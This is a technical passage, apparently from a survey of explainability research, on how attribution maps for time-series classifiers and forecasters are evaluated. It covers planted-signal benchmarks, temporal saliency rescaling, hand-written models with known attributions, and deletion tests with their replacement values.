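- an LSTM with input-cell attention, which can also look back at earlier inputs directly;
- a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which slides learned filters along the time axis;
- a transformer.

They reported results only for models with more than 95% accuracy and applied ten attribution methods, including gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and several versions of SHAP. As a control, they shuffled the scores of a randomly chosen method over the cells.

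### Precision, recall and the areas under their curves

Precision is the share of high-scoring cells that lie in the planted region, and recall is the share of planted cells that score highly. Ismail and colleagues weight both by the size of the scores. If S stands for the sum of the scores of a group of cells, then

precision = S(planted cells above the cut) / S(all cells above the cut)

recall = S(planted cells above the cut) / S(all planted cells)

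Precision and recall are computed first for the top-scoring cells that together hold 10% of the total score, then for those that hold 20%, and so on up to 100%. AUP is the area under the resulting precision curve, AUR is the area under the recall curve, and AUPR is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall.

Suppose the planted cells are A and C, and the scores are 5 for A, 3 for B, 1 for C and 1 for D. With the cut below B, precision is 5/8, or 0.63, and recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Counting cells would give 0.5 for both. Because of the weighting, recall rises to 1 if the score of C drops to zero, even though the map then misses half of the planted cells. High weighted recall therefore doesn't guarantee that a map covers the whole region.

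The researchers also ran a deletion test on the same models. They overwrote the cells above each cut with fresh draws from the background process and recorded how far accuracy fell. Using fresh draws avoids the strange inputs that zeros would create, but the training data still never include a half-erased box.

### The right time steps but the wrong channels

Most combinations of network and method failed to recover the planted region. The maps often found the right time steps, but within those steps they gave high scores to nearly all channels, whether or not a channel carried the signal. Recall by channel was therefore very high and precision very low. In a hospital, a map with the same flaw could correctly show when a patient's readings triggered the model's alarm but not which vital sign was responsible.

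The choice of network affected precision and recall more than any other factor, while the attribution methods hardly differed. For the LSTM, deleting the highest-scored cells lowered accuracy at about the same rate as deleting cells in the shuffled order. For the TCN, accuracy fell most steeply on every dataset with gradients and SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input). But in most cases the methods with the steepest falls had the lowest precision and recall, so a steep fall did not indicate a correct map. Baer, Grau and colleagues examined this conflict between the two kinds of test more closely in 2025.

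To test whether the time axis was the cause, Ismail and colleagues gave the same tables to an image network, which treats both axes alike. Its maps did separate the informative channels from the rest. The researchers also fed 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits to a TCN as 28 channels of 28 steps, two channels of 392 steps, or one channel of 784 steps. The maps were readable with one channel and got worse with two or more. They conclude that attribution fails when an input has both a time axis and a channel axis, but leave the mechanism as an open question.

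A NeurIPS reviewer of *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020) objected that most of the data were images with one axis relabelled as time, and asked for processes with realistic dependence over time. The published benchmark includes autoregressive backgrounds, but its signal is still a constant shift in a block of cells, and its channels are independent of each other, unlike a patient's heart rate and blood pressure.

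### Temporal saliency rescaling

Because the maps located steps better than channels, Ismail and colleagues proposed a procedure that scores the two separately. Temporal saliency rescaling works on top of any attribution method:

1. Compute the ordinary attribution map for the series.
2. Set all channels at one time step to zero, compute the map again and add up the absolute changes over all cells. The sum is the time relevance of that step. Repeat this for every step.
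3. At each step whose time relevance exceeds a threshold, set one channel at a time to zero and add up the changes in the same way. The sum is the channel relevance. At all other steps, channel relevance is zero.
4. Multiply the two numbers to get the final score of each cell.

With gradients on the TCN, rescaling raised AUP from 0.328 to 0.381 on a middle-box dataset and from 0.229 to 0.326 on a moving-box dataset. AUR rose from 0.457 to 0.471 on the first and from 0.394 to 0.456 on the second. The maps also looked better for most other methods, but not for SmoothGrad, possibly because its random noise changes the map even when nothing else does.

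These gains are hard to judge because the researchers don't report figures for the shuffled control alongside them. A random ranking's expected precision equals the share of planted cells. If the middle box had its normal size, that share was above 35%, and an AUP of 0.381 would be close to chance.

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. A series with 50 steps and 50 channels needs up to 2,550 maps if every step passes the threshold. One NeurIPS reviewer complained that the paper gives no guidance on choosing that threshold. A variant needs only 100 maps because it computes one relevance score for each step and one for each channel, then multiplies them. But it cannot describe a model that uses channel 1 only at step 1 and channel 2 only at step 2, because the products for channel 1 at step 2 and channel 2 at step 1 would also be high.

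Rescaling also measures how the map changes, not how the output changes. A linear model has the same gradient at every input, so rescaling its gradients gives every cell a score of zero. In the earlier example, f(x) = 2·x₁ + max(x₃, x₄) with input (1, 5, 4, 3), setting x₁ to zero leaves all four gradients unchanged. Step 1 therefore scores zero, although it supplies 2 of the 6 units of output. Only step 3 gets a positive score, because removing it makes x₄ the maximum.

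### Signals that have no place in time

Precision and recall can be computed only when the signal occupies known time steps, but many real signals aren't confined to particular time steps. An engineer may diagnose a worn bearing from the frequency of its vibration, which is a property of the whole recording. Schröder, Zamanian and Ahmidi (2023) call such signals latent features and report, in *Post-hoc Saliency Methods Fail to Capture Latent Feature Importance in Time Series Data*, that attribution methods fail systematically on them.

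Their extended study, *What about the Latent Space?* (2023), compares both kinds of signal in ten simulated experiments. In four, the class depends on a pattern that lasts a fifth of the series and sits at the start, in the middle, at the end or at a random position. In the other six, it depends on the frequency, phase or amplitude of the dominant sine wave, alone or mixed with others. The researchers applied integrated gradients, DeepLIFT (which propagates differences from a reference input back through the network), LIME and KernelSHAP to several classifiers, and examined the weights of an LSTM with input-cell attention. When the signal was latent, the methods did not produce interpretable maps. The study reports similar experiments on vibration data from real bearings.

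Poor accuracy cannot explain most of these failures. The convolutional networks classified frequency, phase and amplitude with 96% to 100% accuracy, but reached only 62% to 87% on the short patterns, which have a definite location for a map to find. Some other results are uninformative because the model had learned almost nothing that a map could show. The plain LSTM, for example, scored 52% on phase.

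A map can be unreadable and still faithful. Consider a model that measures the strength of one frequency ω in a series of T steps:

f(x) = (Σ xₜ cos ωt)² + (Σ xₜ sin ωt)²

If the input is a pure wave, xₜ = cos ωt, over a whole number of cycles, integrated gradients with a zero reference gives step t a score of (T/2)·cos² ωt. The scores add up to the output exactly. They are highest at the peaks and troughs and zero where the wave crosses zero. Delaying the wave by a quarter of a cycle moves the highest scores to the steps that had scored zero, but the output stays the same. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) makes this point about a classifier of single sine waves, where what matters is the distance between the highlighted peaks rather than which peaks the method highlights.

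One remedy is to attribute the output to frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites the series as a sum of waves without losing information, so the model can be treated as a function of the strengths of those waves, and the usual methods apply. In the example, this attributes the whole output to ω. In *Explanation Space* (2024), a few frequencies dominate the explanation of a classifier trained on FordA, a public dataset of engine noise, while the map over time steps is complex and hard to follow. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) describes a related difficulty with a model that infers heart rate from an optical pulse sensor. Every reading mixes the heartbeat with interference, so the score for a single time step cannot show which of the two the model used.

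Someone who doesn't know what kind of signal a model relies on has to choose among these views. *What about the Latent Space?* recommends comparing maps from several methods. A single highlighted segment suggests a local pattern. If the maps make no sense, the study recommends looking at counterfactuals, which are similar series that the model puts in the other class. In its amplitude and phase experiments, the counterfactuals correctly showed the change in the peaks.

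### A planted-signal benchmark for forecasters

In July 2026, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, extended the design to forecasting. Their synthetic task gives a model 96 past steps of four channels and asks for the next 24. Each channel has its own level, scale and daily cycle, which continue into the future, and a mixture of slower and faster waves, which appears only in the past and is therefore irrelevant to the forecast. With probability one half, a channel also contains a planted event that changes its future. There are three versions of the event:

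- "Pulse" is a bump six steps long.
- "Decoy" is the same bump plus a weaker, noisier copy elsewhere in the channel. The copy helps to predict the future, but the answer key excludes it.
- "Trend" is a ramp 24 steps long, whose total rise carries over into the forecast.

Besides AUP and AUR, the researchers report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen planted cell scores higher than a randomly chosen unplanted one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5.

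The task is designed to match the assumptions of the paper's own forecaster, IB-Forecast, which has a built-in mask. Its final forecasting stage receives only the stretches of input that the mask selects, plus each channel's level, scale and cycle. In the table, the gradient, integrated gradients, occlusion and learned-mask rows show explanations of IB-Forecast. The rows for PatchDecomp and the Temporal Fusion Transformer (TFT) show those models' built-in explanations. PatchDecomp builds its forecast as a sum of contributions from stretches of input, and TFT has readable attention weights.

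| Explanation | AUROC, pulse | AUROC, decoy | AUROC, trend | AUP, pulse | AUR, pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast's mask | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| PatchDecomp's contributions | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Occlusion | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| ExtremalMask (learned mask) | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
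| Integrated gradients | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| TFT's attention weights | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.49 |

These results are much better than the 2020 results. On the pulse task, even simple gradients rank a planted cell above an unplanted one 85% of the time, and the AUP of integrated gradients is about 20 times that of random scores. This doesn't show that the methods have improved, because a tall bump in one of four channels is easier to find than a small shift spread over many of 50.

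An AUR below that of random scores is not evidence that a method does worse than chance. Random scores beat integrated gradients on AUR by 0.49 to 0.23, probably because AUR is computed here by varying a threshold on the size of the scores. Random scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half of the planted cells lie above an average threshold. Integrated gradients produces a few large scores and many small ones, so most planted cells fall below most thresholds, even though they usually score higher than the unplanted cells.

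All the methods do poorly on the trend task, and Zheng and colleagues blame the answer key. The forecast depends on how far the ramp rises, which a model could estimate from a few points near the ramp's two ends, but the key marks all 24 steps. A map that showed exactly what such a model used would have low recall.

The decoy task has a similar problem. Zheng and colleagues attribute PatchDecomp's lower score on this task to its forecaster, which uses the decoy. IB-Forecast also used the decoy when they weakened the penalty on what the mask lets through, and its AUROC fell to between 0.09 and 0.36. The mask still determined which values reached the forecasting stage, so it accurately showed what the model used. The score was low because the model relied more on the decoy than on the planted signal, which didn't match the answer key.

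### When the model does not use the planted signal

The main weakness of planted signals is that the model may not use exactly what the researchers put into the data. A faithful map would then differ from the answer key. Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2025), in *TSHAP*, argue for this reason that labels assigned by people are not the correct attributions for a trained model.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) give a simple demonstration with images in *AttributionLab*. They trained a network on two pictures. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller rectangle near the top-left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another circle near the lower-right edge. The network classified both correctly. It still did so when shown only the outer shapes, but when shown only the central shapes it was right half the time, the same as guessing. A map that ignored the central shapes would have been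 faithful, but scored against the answer key it would have appeared to miss most of the signal.

The 2020 benchmark's requirement of 95% accuracy does little to prevent this. With independent Gaussian noise, a normal-sized middle box has at least 875 planted cells, each with a mean of 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages any three of these cells and predicts the class from the sign is right 95.8% of the time, so it meets the requirement while ignoring more than 99% of the planted cells.

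A model can just as easily use cells that carry no signal. A classifier that adds up all 2,500 cells, planted or not, would have a total of about 875 in one class and −875 in the other, with a standard deviation of 50, so it would almost never make a mistake. Even if only 125 cells carried the signal, it would be right 99.4% of the time. A network that added up all 50 channels during the planted steps would do better still, and a faithful map of that network would highlight the right steps and every channel. Ismail and colleagues counted this pattern as a failure of the attribution methods. If models with different architectures learn different solutions, that would also help explain why architecture mattered more than method.

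Autocorrelation makes the answer key less reliable still. In the autoregressive datasets, the value just before the box helps to predict the noise in the first value inside it, so a good classifier subtracts one from the other. For a single channel, the best possible linear classifier has these weights:

| Time step | Weight |
|---|---|
| Last step before the box | −0.90 |
| First step in the box | 0.91 |
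| Each step in the interior | 0.01 |
| Last step in the box | 0.91 |
| First step after the box | −0.90 |

The classifier detects the jumps at the edges and gives almost no weight to the interior. Its gradients are these weights, so they accurately describe how the model responds to small input changes. Yet for a box of 30 steps, only 54% of the total gradient size lies inside the planted region. Like the drift variable in the example by Haufe and colleagues, the two steps outside the box carry no information about the class on their own, but the model uses them to cancel noise.

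None of this shows that the trained networks did use too few cells, too many or only the edges. Ismail and colleagues included the deletion test because they recognised that a model might not need all the informative cells. But when the signal is so redundant, accuracy can stay high even after cells that the model uses are deleted, so the test cannot show which cells the model uses. A more direct check would be to replace the uninformative channels with fresh noise many times and measure how much the model's output changes. If it barely changed, the model would be ignoring those channels, and a map that highlighted them would be wrong. Without such a check, closer agreement with the planted signal's location, including the gain from temporal saliency rescaling, does not show that a map is more faithful to the model.

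### Models specified by hand

Researchers can remove the doubt about what the model uses by writing the model themselves. Le Nguyen and Ifrim use series of 200 steps that are flat except for two segments of sine wave. Their "hypothetical model" is a short program with no training. It counts the cycles in each segment to estimate the frequency, adds the two frequencies and outputs "positive" if the sum is above 60.

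They then assign the correct attributions by formula. Each step in a segment with frequency f gets f − 30, and each step outside the segments gets zero. With frequencies of 50 and 20, the sum is 70 and the answer is positive. The steps in the first segment get +20 because they push the sum above the threshold, and those in the second get −10 because they hold the sum down.

The researchers compare attributions with these values by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two maps in perfect proportion, 0 for unrelated maps and −1 for opposite ones. Their own method, TSHAP, computes Shapley values for a window that slides along the series. Its variants and rivals differed in precision (the share of non-zero scores with the right place and sign) more than in recall:

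| Method | Cosine similarity | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSHAP, sliding window | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| TSHAP, regions of interest | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Sliding WindowSHAP | 0.91 | 0.54 | 0.98 |
| Occlusion of ten segments | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| LIMESegment | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Random scores | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.50 |

The model is certain to use both segments and nothing else, so the low precision in the first row is an error of the method. Windows that overlap the end of a segment spread some of its attribution to nearby flat steps. LIMESegment, a version of LIME for time series, scored below random on precision and recall, and the model's training can't explain those scores.

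The reference input had an even larger effect than the choice of method. On the same model, TSHAP reached a similarity of 0.91 with the training series as references and −0.17 with a series of zeros. A flat series has a frequency sum of zero, so both segments raise the sum relative to it, and the segment with frequency 20 no longer counts as evidence against a positive answer. When the researchers changed the task to explaining the frequency sum relative to zero, the zero series became the right reference and the similarity was 0.92.

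So a hand-written model determines which steps matter but not how much credit each should get. The formula uses a reference point of 30 for each segment and divides credit evenly within a segment. A program that counts cycles would usually return the same count after a small change to any one value, so if faithfulness is defined by the effect of small changes, the correct score for most steps would be zero.

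Zhang and colleagues bring the approach closer to real networks by setting the weights of a 17-layer image network with about 675,000 parameters. The network finds the most common of several target colours by detecting each colour and counting its pixels. They build the detectors from ReLU units, the standard component that outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. For whole numbers x, the expression

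ReLU(ReLU(x − i) − ReLU(x − i − 1))

equals 1 if x is greater than i and 0 otherwise. Subtracting the result for i = N from the result for i = N − 1 leaves 1 only when x is exactly N. Three such detectors, for red, green and blue, recognise a colour. By construction, every pixel in a coloured patch matters equally and the background does not matter.

The pass mark was 0.5 on the F₁ score, which combines precision and recall. Integrated gradients and occlusion failed on this network with a black reference image, even though the true background was only slightly lighter. Both passed once the reference matched the background, in which case integrated gradients gives the background pixels an attribution of exactly zero. DeepSHAP, which combines DeepLIFT with Shapley values, found the relevant pixels but often gave them the wrong sign.

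Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. A method that fails on one fully known network cannot be faithful for every network of that type, but a method that passes may still fail on others. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they studied only images. The cycle counter handles time series but isn't a neural network. A trained forecaster spreads its computation over many overlapping features that nobody chose, and this may cause the errors that matter in practice.

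Researchers can also use a known model to check other tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the true attributions and by a deletion test. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.61. They then imitated how trained networks behave on off-distribution inputs by adding circuits that disturb the output whenever an unfamiliar colour appears. The correlation fell to 0.47. For the reverse test, which inserts pixels into a blank image in order of score, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.02.

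## Deleting the highest-scored time steps from real series

Real heartbeat recordings contain no planted signal, and the networks that classify them have no readable formula. Researchers can still test an attribution map by acting on it. If the map correctly marks the time steps that the model uses, overwriting those steps should change the output more than overwriting others. Šimić, Veas and Sabol (2025), in *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation*, describe this deletion test as the most popular way of estimating faithfulness. It works as follows:

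1. Rank the time steps of one series from the highest score to the lowest.
2. Overwrite the highest-scored step, or a block of them, with a replacement value such as zero.
3. Run the changed series through the model and record its confidence in the class it originally predicted.
4. Overwrite the next steps in the ranking as well, run the model again, and continue until a chosen share of the series is gone.
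5. Plot the confidence against the share deleted.

A good map should produce a curve that falls steeply at the start. For a forecasting model, the test measures the change in the forecast instead of the fall in confidence. The test uses only the order of the scores, so it doesn't check their sizes.

### From photographs to time series

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, developed the procedure for images. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and filled the 100 highest-scored squares one after another with random colours, which overwrote 15.7% of the picture. They summarised the curve by the average fall in the class score f over L deletions:

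AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ from k = 0 to L of [ f(x) − f(x with the top k squares overwritten) ]

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which the same researchers had helped to develop, did best on all three collections of photographs. On one collection, the gradient maps did worse than deleting squares in random order. The classifier was trained on a different collection, and the researchers suggest that gradients become unreliable on images unlike the training data.

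Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*, brought the idea to time series. They trained a small convolutional network, an LSTM and, where one was available, a larger ResNet-type convolutional network on nine datasets from the public UCR archive and one heartbeat dataset. They changed all the points scored above a threshold at once, for example the top 10%, rather than deleting step by step, and measured the change in accuracy on the test set.

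They made this change in four ways. Two altered single points, by setting them to zero or by subtracting them from the maximum ("inverse"). The other two altered a short stretch starting at each high-scored point, by reversing it or by replacing it with its mean, in order to disturb slopes and patterns. As a control, the researchers changed the same number of randomly chosen points. With zeros as the replacement, the average changes in accuracy were:

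| Points chosen by | Small convolutional network | LSTM | ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| LIME | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Random choice | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Changing the points that DeepLIFT scored highest reduced accuracy most on the small convolutional network and not at all on the LSTM. SHAP was the only method that beat random choice for every network and every kind of change, and the researchers concluded that it works robustly across models. But changing the highest-scored points had no more effect than changing random ones in 19 of the 60 combinations of network, method and kind of change. Nine of those 19 used the inverse, which changed the small convolutional network's accuracy by 0.45 even when applied to random points. Applying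 it to SHAP's highest-scored points changed that network's accuracy by 0.46, and the study doesn't report the spread across datasets needed to judge whether the difference is meaningful.

A single threshold also gives only one point on the deletion curve. Šimić and colleagues note that it can miss fluctuations in the model's output, which may indicate a wrong ranking or an unsuitable replacement.

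### Why the test needs a second ordering

A steep fall in the model's confidence is weak evidence on its own, because the overwritten series may be so unlike the training data that confidence collapses whichever steps are deleted. In early experiments, Šimić and colleagues saw the predicted probability go from 1 to 0 after minimal changes, regardless of how relevant the changed steps were. A test that deleted only the highest-scored steps would have made the attribution map look excellent.

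The remedy in Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022), *Perturbation Effect*, is to delete the lowest-scored steps first as well and compare the two curves. The degradation score is the average gap between them over m deletions:

DS = (1/m) Σ (confidence with lowest-scored deleted first − confidence with highest-scored deleted first)

Suppose the model's confidence is 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 after deleting the one, two and three lowest-scored time steps, and 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 after deleting the same numbers of highest-scored steps. The gaps are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5, so the degradation score, which is the average gap, is 1.4/3, or about 0.47. If the replacement had lowered confidence equally at every time step, both orders might have given 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The highest-first curve would be the same, but the degradation score would be zero.

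Baer et al. give the score's range as −1 to 1. A negative score means that deleting the steps scored as unimportant did more damage than deleting those scored as important. Samek and colleagues had defined almost the same quantity in an appendix and used it to compare ways of overwriting pixels.

The result depends on how many steps are deleted. Once every step has been replaced with the same fixed value, both deletion orders give the same series and the gap is zero. The 2022 paper therefore introduced a version that gives more weight to gaps early in the deletion, and a separate measure of how consistently a method separates important steps from unimportant ones across a dataset.

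The function from the first section, f(x) = 2·x₁ + max(x₃, x₄) with input (1, 5, 4, 3), shows how the choice of summary affects a comparison. Its output is 6 before any steps are deleted, and each deleted step is replaced with zero. Occlusion gives steps 2 and 4 the same score, so the software breaks the tie arbitrarily.

| Ranking | Outputs, highest first | Outputs, lowest first | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
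| Shapley values: 3, 1, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 4, 0 | 2.00 |
| Occlusion: 1, 3, 4, 2 | 4, 3, 0, 0 | 6, 6, 2, 0 | 1.75 |
| Occlusion: 1, 3, 2, 4 | 4, 3, 3, 0 | 6, 6, 2, 0 | 1.00 |

The gaps can exceed 1 because this output is not a probability. Occlusion identifies the single deletion that lowers the output most, so its highest-first curve falls faster at the start. Shapley values still have the larger average gap, because deleting their lowest-scored steps first preserves more of the output. Breaking the tie differently changes occlusion's result from 1.75 to 1.00 without changing its map.

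The other common control is to delete time steps in random order. In *Inherently Interpretable Time Series Classification via Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Cheung and colleagues (2023) removed time steps in blocks of 5%, highest-scored first, until half the series was gone, which takes ten model calls. They averaged the fall in the class score and subtracted the average for three random orders. A score of zero means that the map ranks steps no better than chance.

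On their synthetic web-traffic data, SHAP scored below zero for every version of one network. The researchers used only 500 random samples to score 1,008 time steps, so this doesn't show that exact Shapley values would fail. On 85 real datasets, the attention weights built into one of their model designs averaged −0.10, about the same as chance. Maps built into their other three designs averaged between 5.8 and 6.0.

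Comparison with random order is not entirely fair, because random deletions are scattered while high scores often cluster. *Illuminating Salient Contributions in Neuron Activation with Attribution Equilibrium* (2022) reports that scattered noise distorts an image network's predictions more than changes confined to one detailed region. If the same is true of a heartbeat classifier, dozens of isolated zeros could do more damage than one gap over the important wave, and a correct map could score worse than random order. Deleting random blocks of the same length as the highlighted stretches would be a fairer control.

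### Insertion tests

An insertion test starts from a fully overwritten series and restores the true values, highest-scored first. If the map is good, the model's confidence should recover quickly. With a fixed replacement value, restoring the top ten steps of a 100-step series gives the same input as deleting the bottom 90. The insertion curve is therefore the lowest-first deletion curve in reverse, and a degradation score computed over the whole series already includes it.

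Deletion from the top and insertion differ most when steps are redundant, because deletion tests a step's effect with the others present and insertion tests it without them. With the input (1, 5, 4, 4) from the first section, deleting step 3 alone has no effect, but inserting it alone into a series of zeros raises the output from 0 to 4.

Insertion also gives the model unfamiliar inputs, since it begins with a series made almost entirely of replacement values. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) finds that, for images, such inputs make the rankings from both insertion and deletion less reliable.

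### What a fall in confidence shows

Suppose that deleting the 50 highest-scored steps of a series lowers the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.30. This shows that the 50 steps mattered as a group, given the value used to replace them. It doesn't show that each step mattered, since three of the 50 might account for the whole fall. It also doesn't show that the remaining steps are unimportant.

If the model's confidence barely changes, the scores may be wrong, but redundant neighbouring steps or positive and negative effects that cancel out can produce the same result.

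When a model is very confident, deleting steps that influence its output may also barely change its confidence. A two-class network typically adds up evidence into a score z and converts it to a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If z is 10, the confidence is 0.99995. Deleting steps that supply half the evidence lowers z to 5 and the confidence to 0.993, a fall of less than 0.01. Deleting the other half then lowers the confidence to 0.5. The second fall is about 70 times as large as the first, although both halves contribute equally to z. Recording z instead avoids this distortion, and Samek and colleagues did so in their comparison of overwriting methods.

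### Changes in the prediction and losses of accuracy

Samek and colleagues tracked the score of the class the model had predicted, so they needed no true labels. Schlegel and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends on the labels and can lead to a different conclusion. If deletion lowers the confidence in a correct prediction from 0.99 to 0.55, accuracy stays the same even though the effect on the model is large. Accuracy rises when deletion turns a wrong prediction into a right one, so a map that found exactly the steps behind the error counts as a failure.

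A study of electrocardiograms (ECGs) by Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026), *Signal or noise?*, also used the true labels. The researchers tested 12 attribution methods on networks trained to recognise nine diagnoses and overwrote the highest-scored points in steps of 1% until 30% of each ECG was gone. They measured AUROC, which in this case is the probability that the model scores an ECG with the diagnosis above one without it. It fell to about 0.50, the level of guessing, when SmoothGrad chose the points, but only to 0.92 when GradCAM did. (GradCAM builds its map from the activity of a network's convolutional layers.)

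AUROC depends only on how the model ranks the ECGs. If the predicted probability fell from 0.9 to 0.4 for every ECG with the diagnosis and from 0.1 to 0.05 for every other ECG, AUROC would stay at 1, even though no ECG would now reach the usual cut-off of 0.5. The study also doesn't describe a control that overwrites points in random order. Each overwritten point received a little noise, so a method with scattered high scores would spread noise over the whole heartbeat, which might explain part of SmoothGrad's result.

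*Robust explainer recommendation for time series classification* measures how much accuracy a committee of other classifiers loses, rather than the model whose predictions the maps explain. The committee is trained on the same data as that model. If the model relies on a recording artefact that the committee ignores, a faithful map will highlight the artefact and score badly, while a map of the medically relevant wave would score well even if the model never used that wave. This test suits someone who wants to know which parts of the data distinguish the classes, but it doesn't measure faithfulness to a particular model.

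### A good average can hide failures on individual series

The results so far are averages over many series, whereas a doctor looks at the map for one patient. Wei, Turbé and Mengaldo (2024), in *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods*, examined how the effect of deletion varies from series to series. They applied six attribution methods to convolutional, LSTM and transformer classifiers on one synthetic and 20 public datasets. For each series they computed a normalised drop:

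drop = (original confidence − confidence after deletion) / original confidence

A drop of 0 means that the confidence did not change, and a drop of 1 means that none was left.

The synthetic task resembles the hand-written cycle counter's, with a threshold of 60 for the sum of two wave frequencies. The researchers took the points with positive DeepSHAP scores and replaced the top 15% with noise. The mean drop was a promising 0.66, but of the four series that the paper shows in detail, two had large drops and two had almost none. The high-scored points were clustered in a high-frequency segment in the series with large drops and spread over the whole series in the other two.

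A mean of 0.66 could arise if confidence falls by about two thirds on every series, or if it falls to zero on 66 series in 100 and doesn't change on the other 34. In the second case, about a third of the maps would highlight points that made no difference when deleted, and the average doesn't show which maps those are.

Wei and colleagues therefore plot the whole distribution of drops and describe its shape with two statistics, skewness and kurtosis. Skewness is strongly negative when most drops are large and only a few are small. Kurtosis is high when the drops bunch tightly around one value. They consider a method robust if its drops have strongly negative skewness and high kurtosis.

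Kurtosis can be misleading on its own. In tests on the synthetic data with added noise, KernelSHAP had the highest kurtosis of the six methods for the convolutional network and the LSTM, but the lowest average drop. Its drops were consistent because nearly all of them were close to zero. Wei and colleagues advise checking the average first and looking at the distribution only if the average is satisfactory.

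Sampled Shapley values did best overall for the LSTM and the transformer, and DeepSHAP did best for the convolutional network. With the LSTM and the transformer, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP (a SHAP version of integrated gradients) worked on some datasets and failed on others. A good average on public benchmarks is therefore limited evidence that a method will work on a new dataset, and even weaker evidence that it will work on a particular series in that dataset.

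However, a small drop doesn't always mean that the map is bad. The test overwrites 15% of the points with positive scores, and the number of such points differs between series. If one series has 1,000 and another has 400, the test overwrites 150 values in the first and 60 in the second. Part of the variation in drops may therefore reflect how many values the test overwrote.

Wei and colleagues point out that the size of the drop can also depend on how far a series lies from the decision boundary, where the model switches from one class to the other. A series with a frequency sum of 61 lies close to the boundary, so slight damage may change its class, while one with a sum of 95 may keep its class after losing much of its signal. Two equally accurate maps could therefore produce very different drops.

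To investigate this, Wei and colleagues retrained the transformer so that its confidence reflected how far a series' sum was from the threshold. For example, a series with a sum of 40 should get a probability of 0.75 for the lower class, and one at the threshold should get 0.5. After this change, large drops became more consistent across series, but the comparison between methods did not change. They conclude that their framework ranks methods reliably regardless of how sensitive the individual series are.

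That conclusion can help someone choose a method, but it doesn't establish whether a particular map can be trusted. The retrained transformer is a different model, so its maps may have changed along with its confidence. The experiment also relied on knowing each series' true distance from the threshold, which nobody knows for a real ECG.

To judge a single heat map, a reader can run the deletion test on that series, deleting the highest-scored steps first, then the lowest-scored first, and then in several random orders. Deleting 5% of the series at a time, up to half of it, takes ten model calls per order. A wide gap between the curves supports the map's ranking for that series and that replacement value. If all the curves stay flat, the map may be wrong, the steps may be redundant, or the series may be far from the decision boundary, and the test cannot show which.

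## How the replacement value changes the result of a deletion test

A deletion test cannot leave a hole in the series, so it needs a replacement value. Five successive readings from the main spike of a heartbeat might be 0.1, 1.1, 2.0, 1.2 and 0.1 millivolts. If the attribution map scores the peak highest and the test replaces it with zero, the model receives 0.1, 1.1, 0, 1.2 and 0.1. No heart produces a spike split in two like this. If the model's confidence falls, it may have been using the peak, or it may simply respond unpredictably to split spikes. Schlegel and Keim (2023) point out in *Introducing the Attribution Stability Indicator* that each further overwritten point adds jumps and cuts to the series, which alone can change some models' predictions.

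The replacement value can also be evidence for one of the classes. Schlegel and colleagues warned in 2019 that a zero might itself indicate an anomaly. Suppose a classifier looks for abnormally tall spikes and uses only the highest reading, m:

probability of "tall" = 1/(1 + e^(−4(m − 1.5)))

For the five readings above, the model gives "tall" a probability of 0.88. Replacing the peak with zero leaves 1.2 as the highest reading and lowers the probability to 0.23, so the map passes the test. The model classifies a lower beat, with readings of 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, as "not tall" with a confidence of 0.92. A faithful map again marks the highest reading, but replacing that reading with zero raises the confidence to 0.97, so this map fails the test even though it is as good as the first.

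Replacing the value at any one of the five positions with 2.0 instead of zero would lower the model's confidence in "not tall" to 0.12, so the test would no longer distinguish a right map from a wrong one.

### Sixteen replacements and no consistent winner

Schlegel and Keim's *A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (2023) is the widest comparison of replacements, covering 16. Nine overwrite single points and seven overwrite stretches a tenth as long as the series. The values include zero, various means, the dataset's maximum and minimum, random values, and values far above or below anything in the data. The reason for overwriting stretches comes from *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020), which argues that changing isolated points cannot test whether a classifier has learned dependencies over time.

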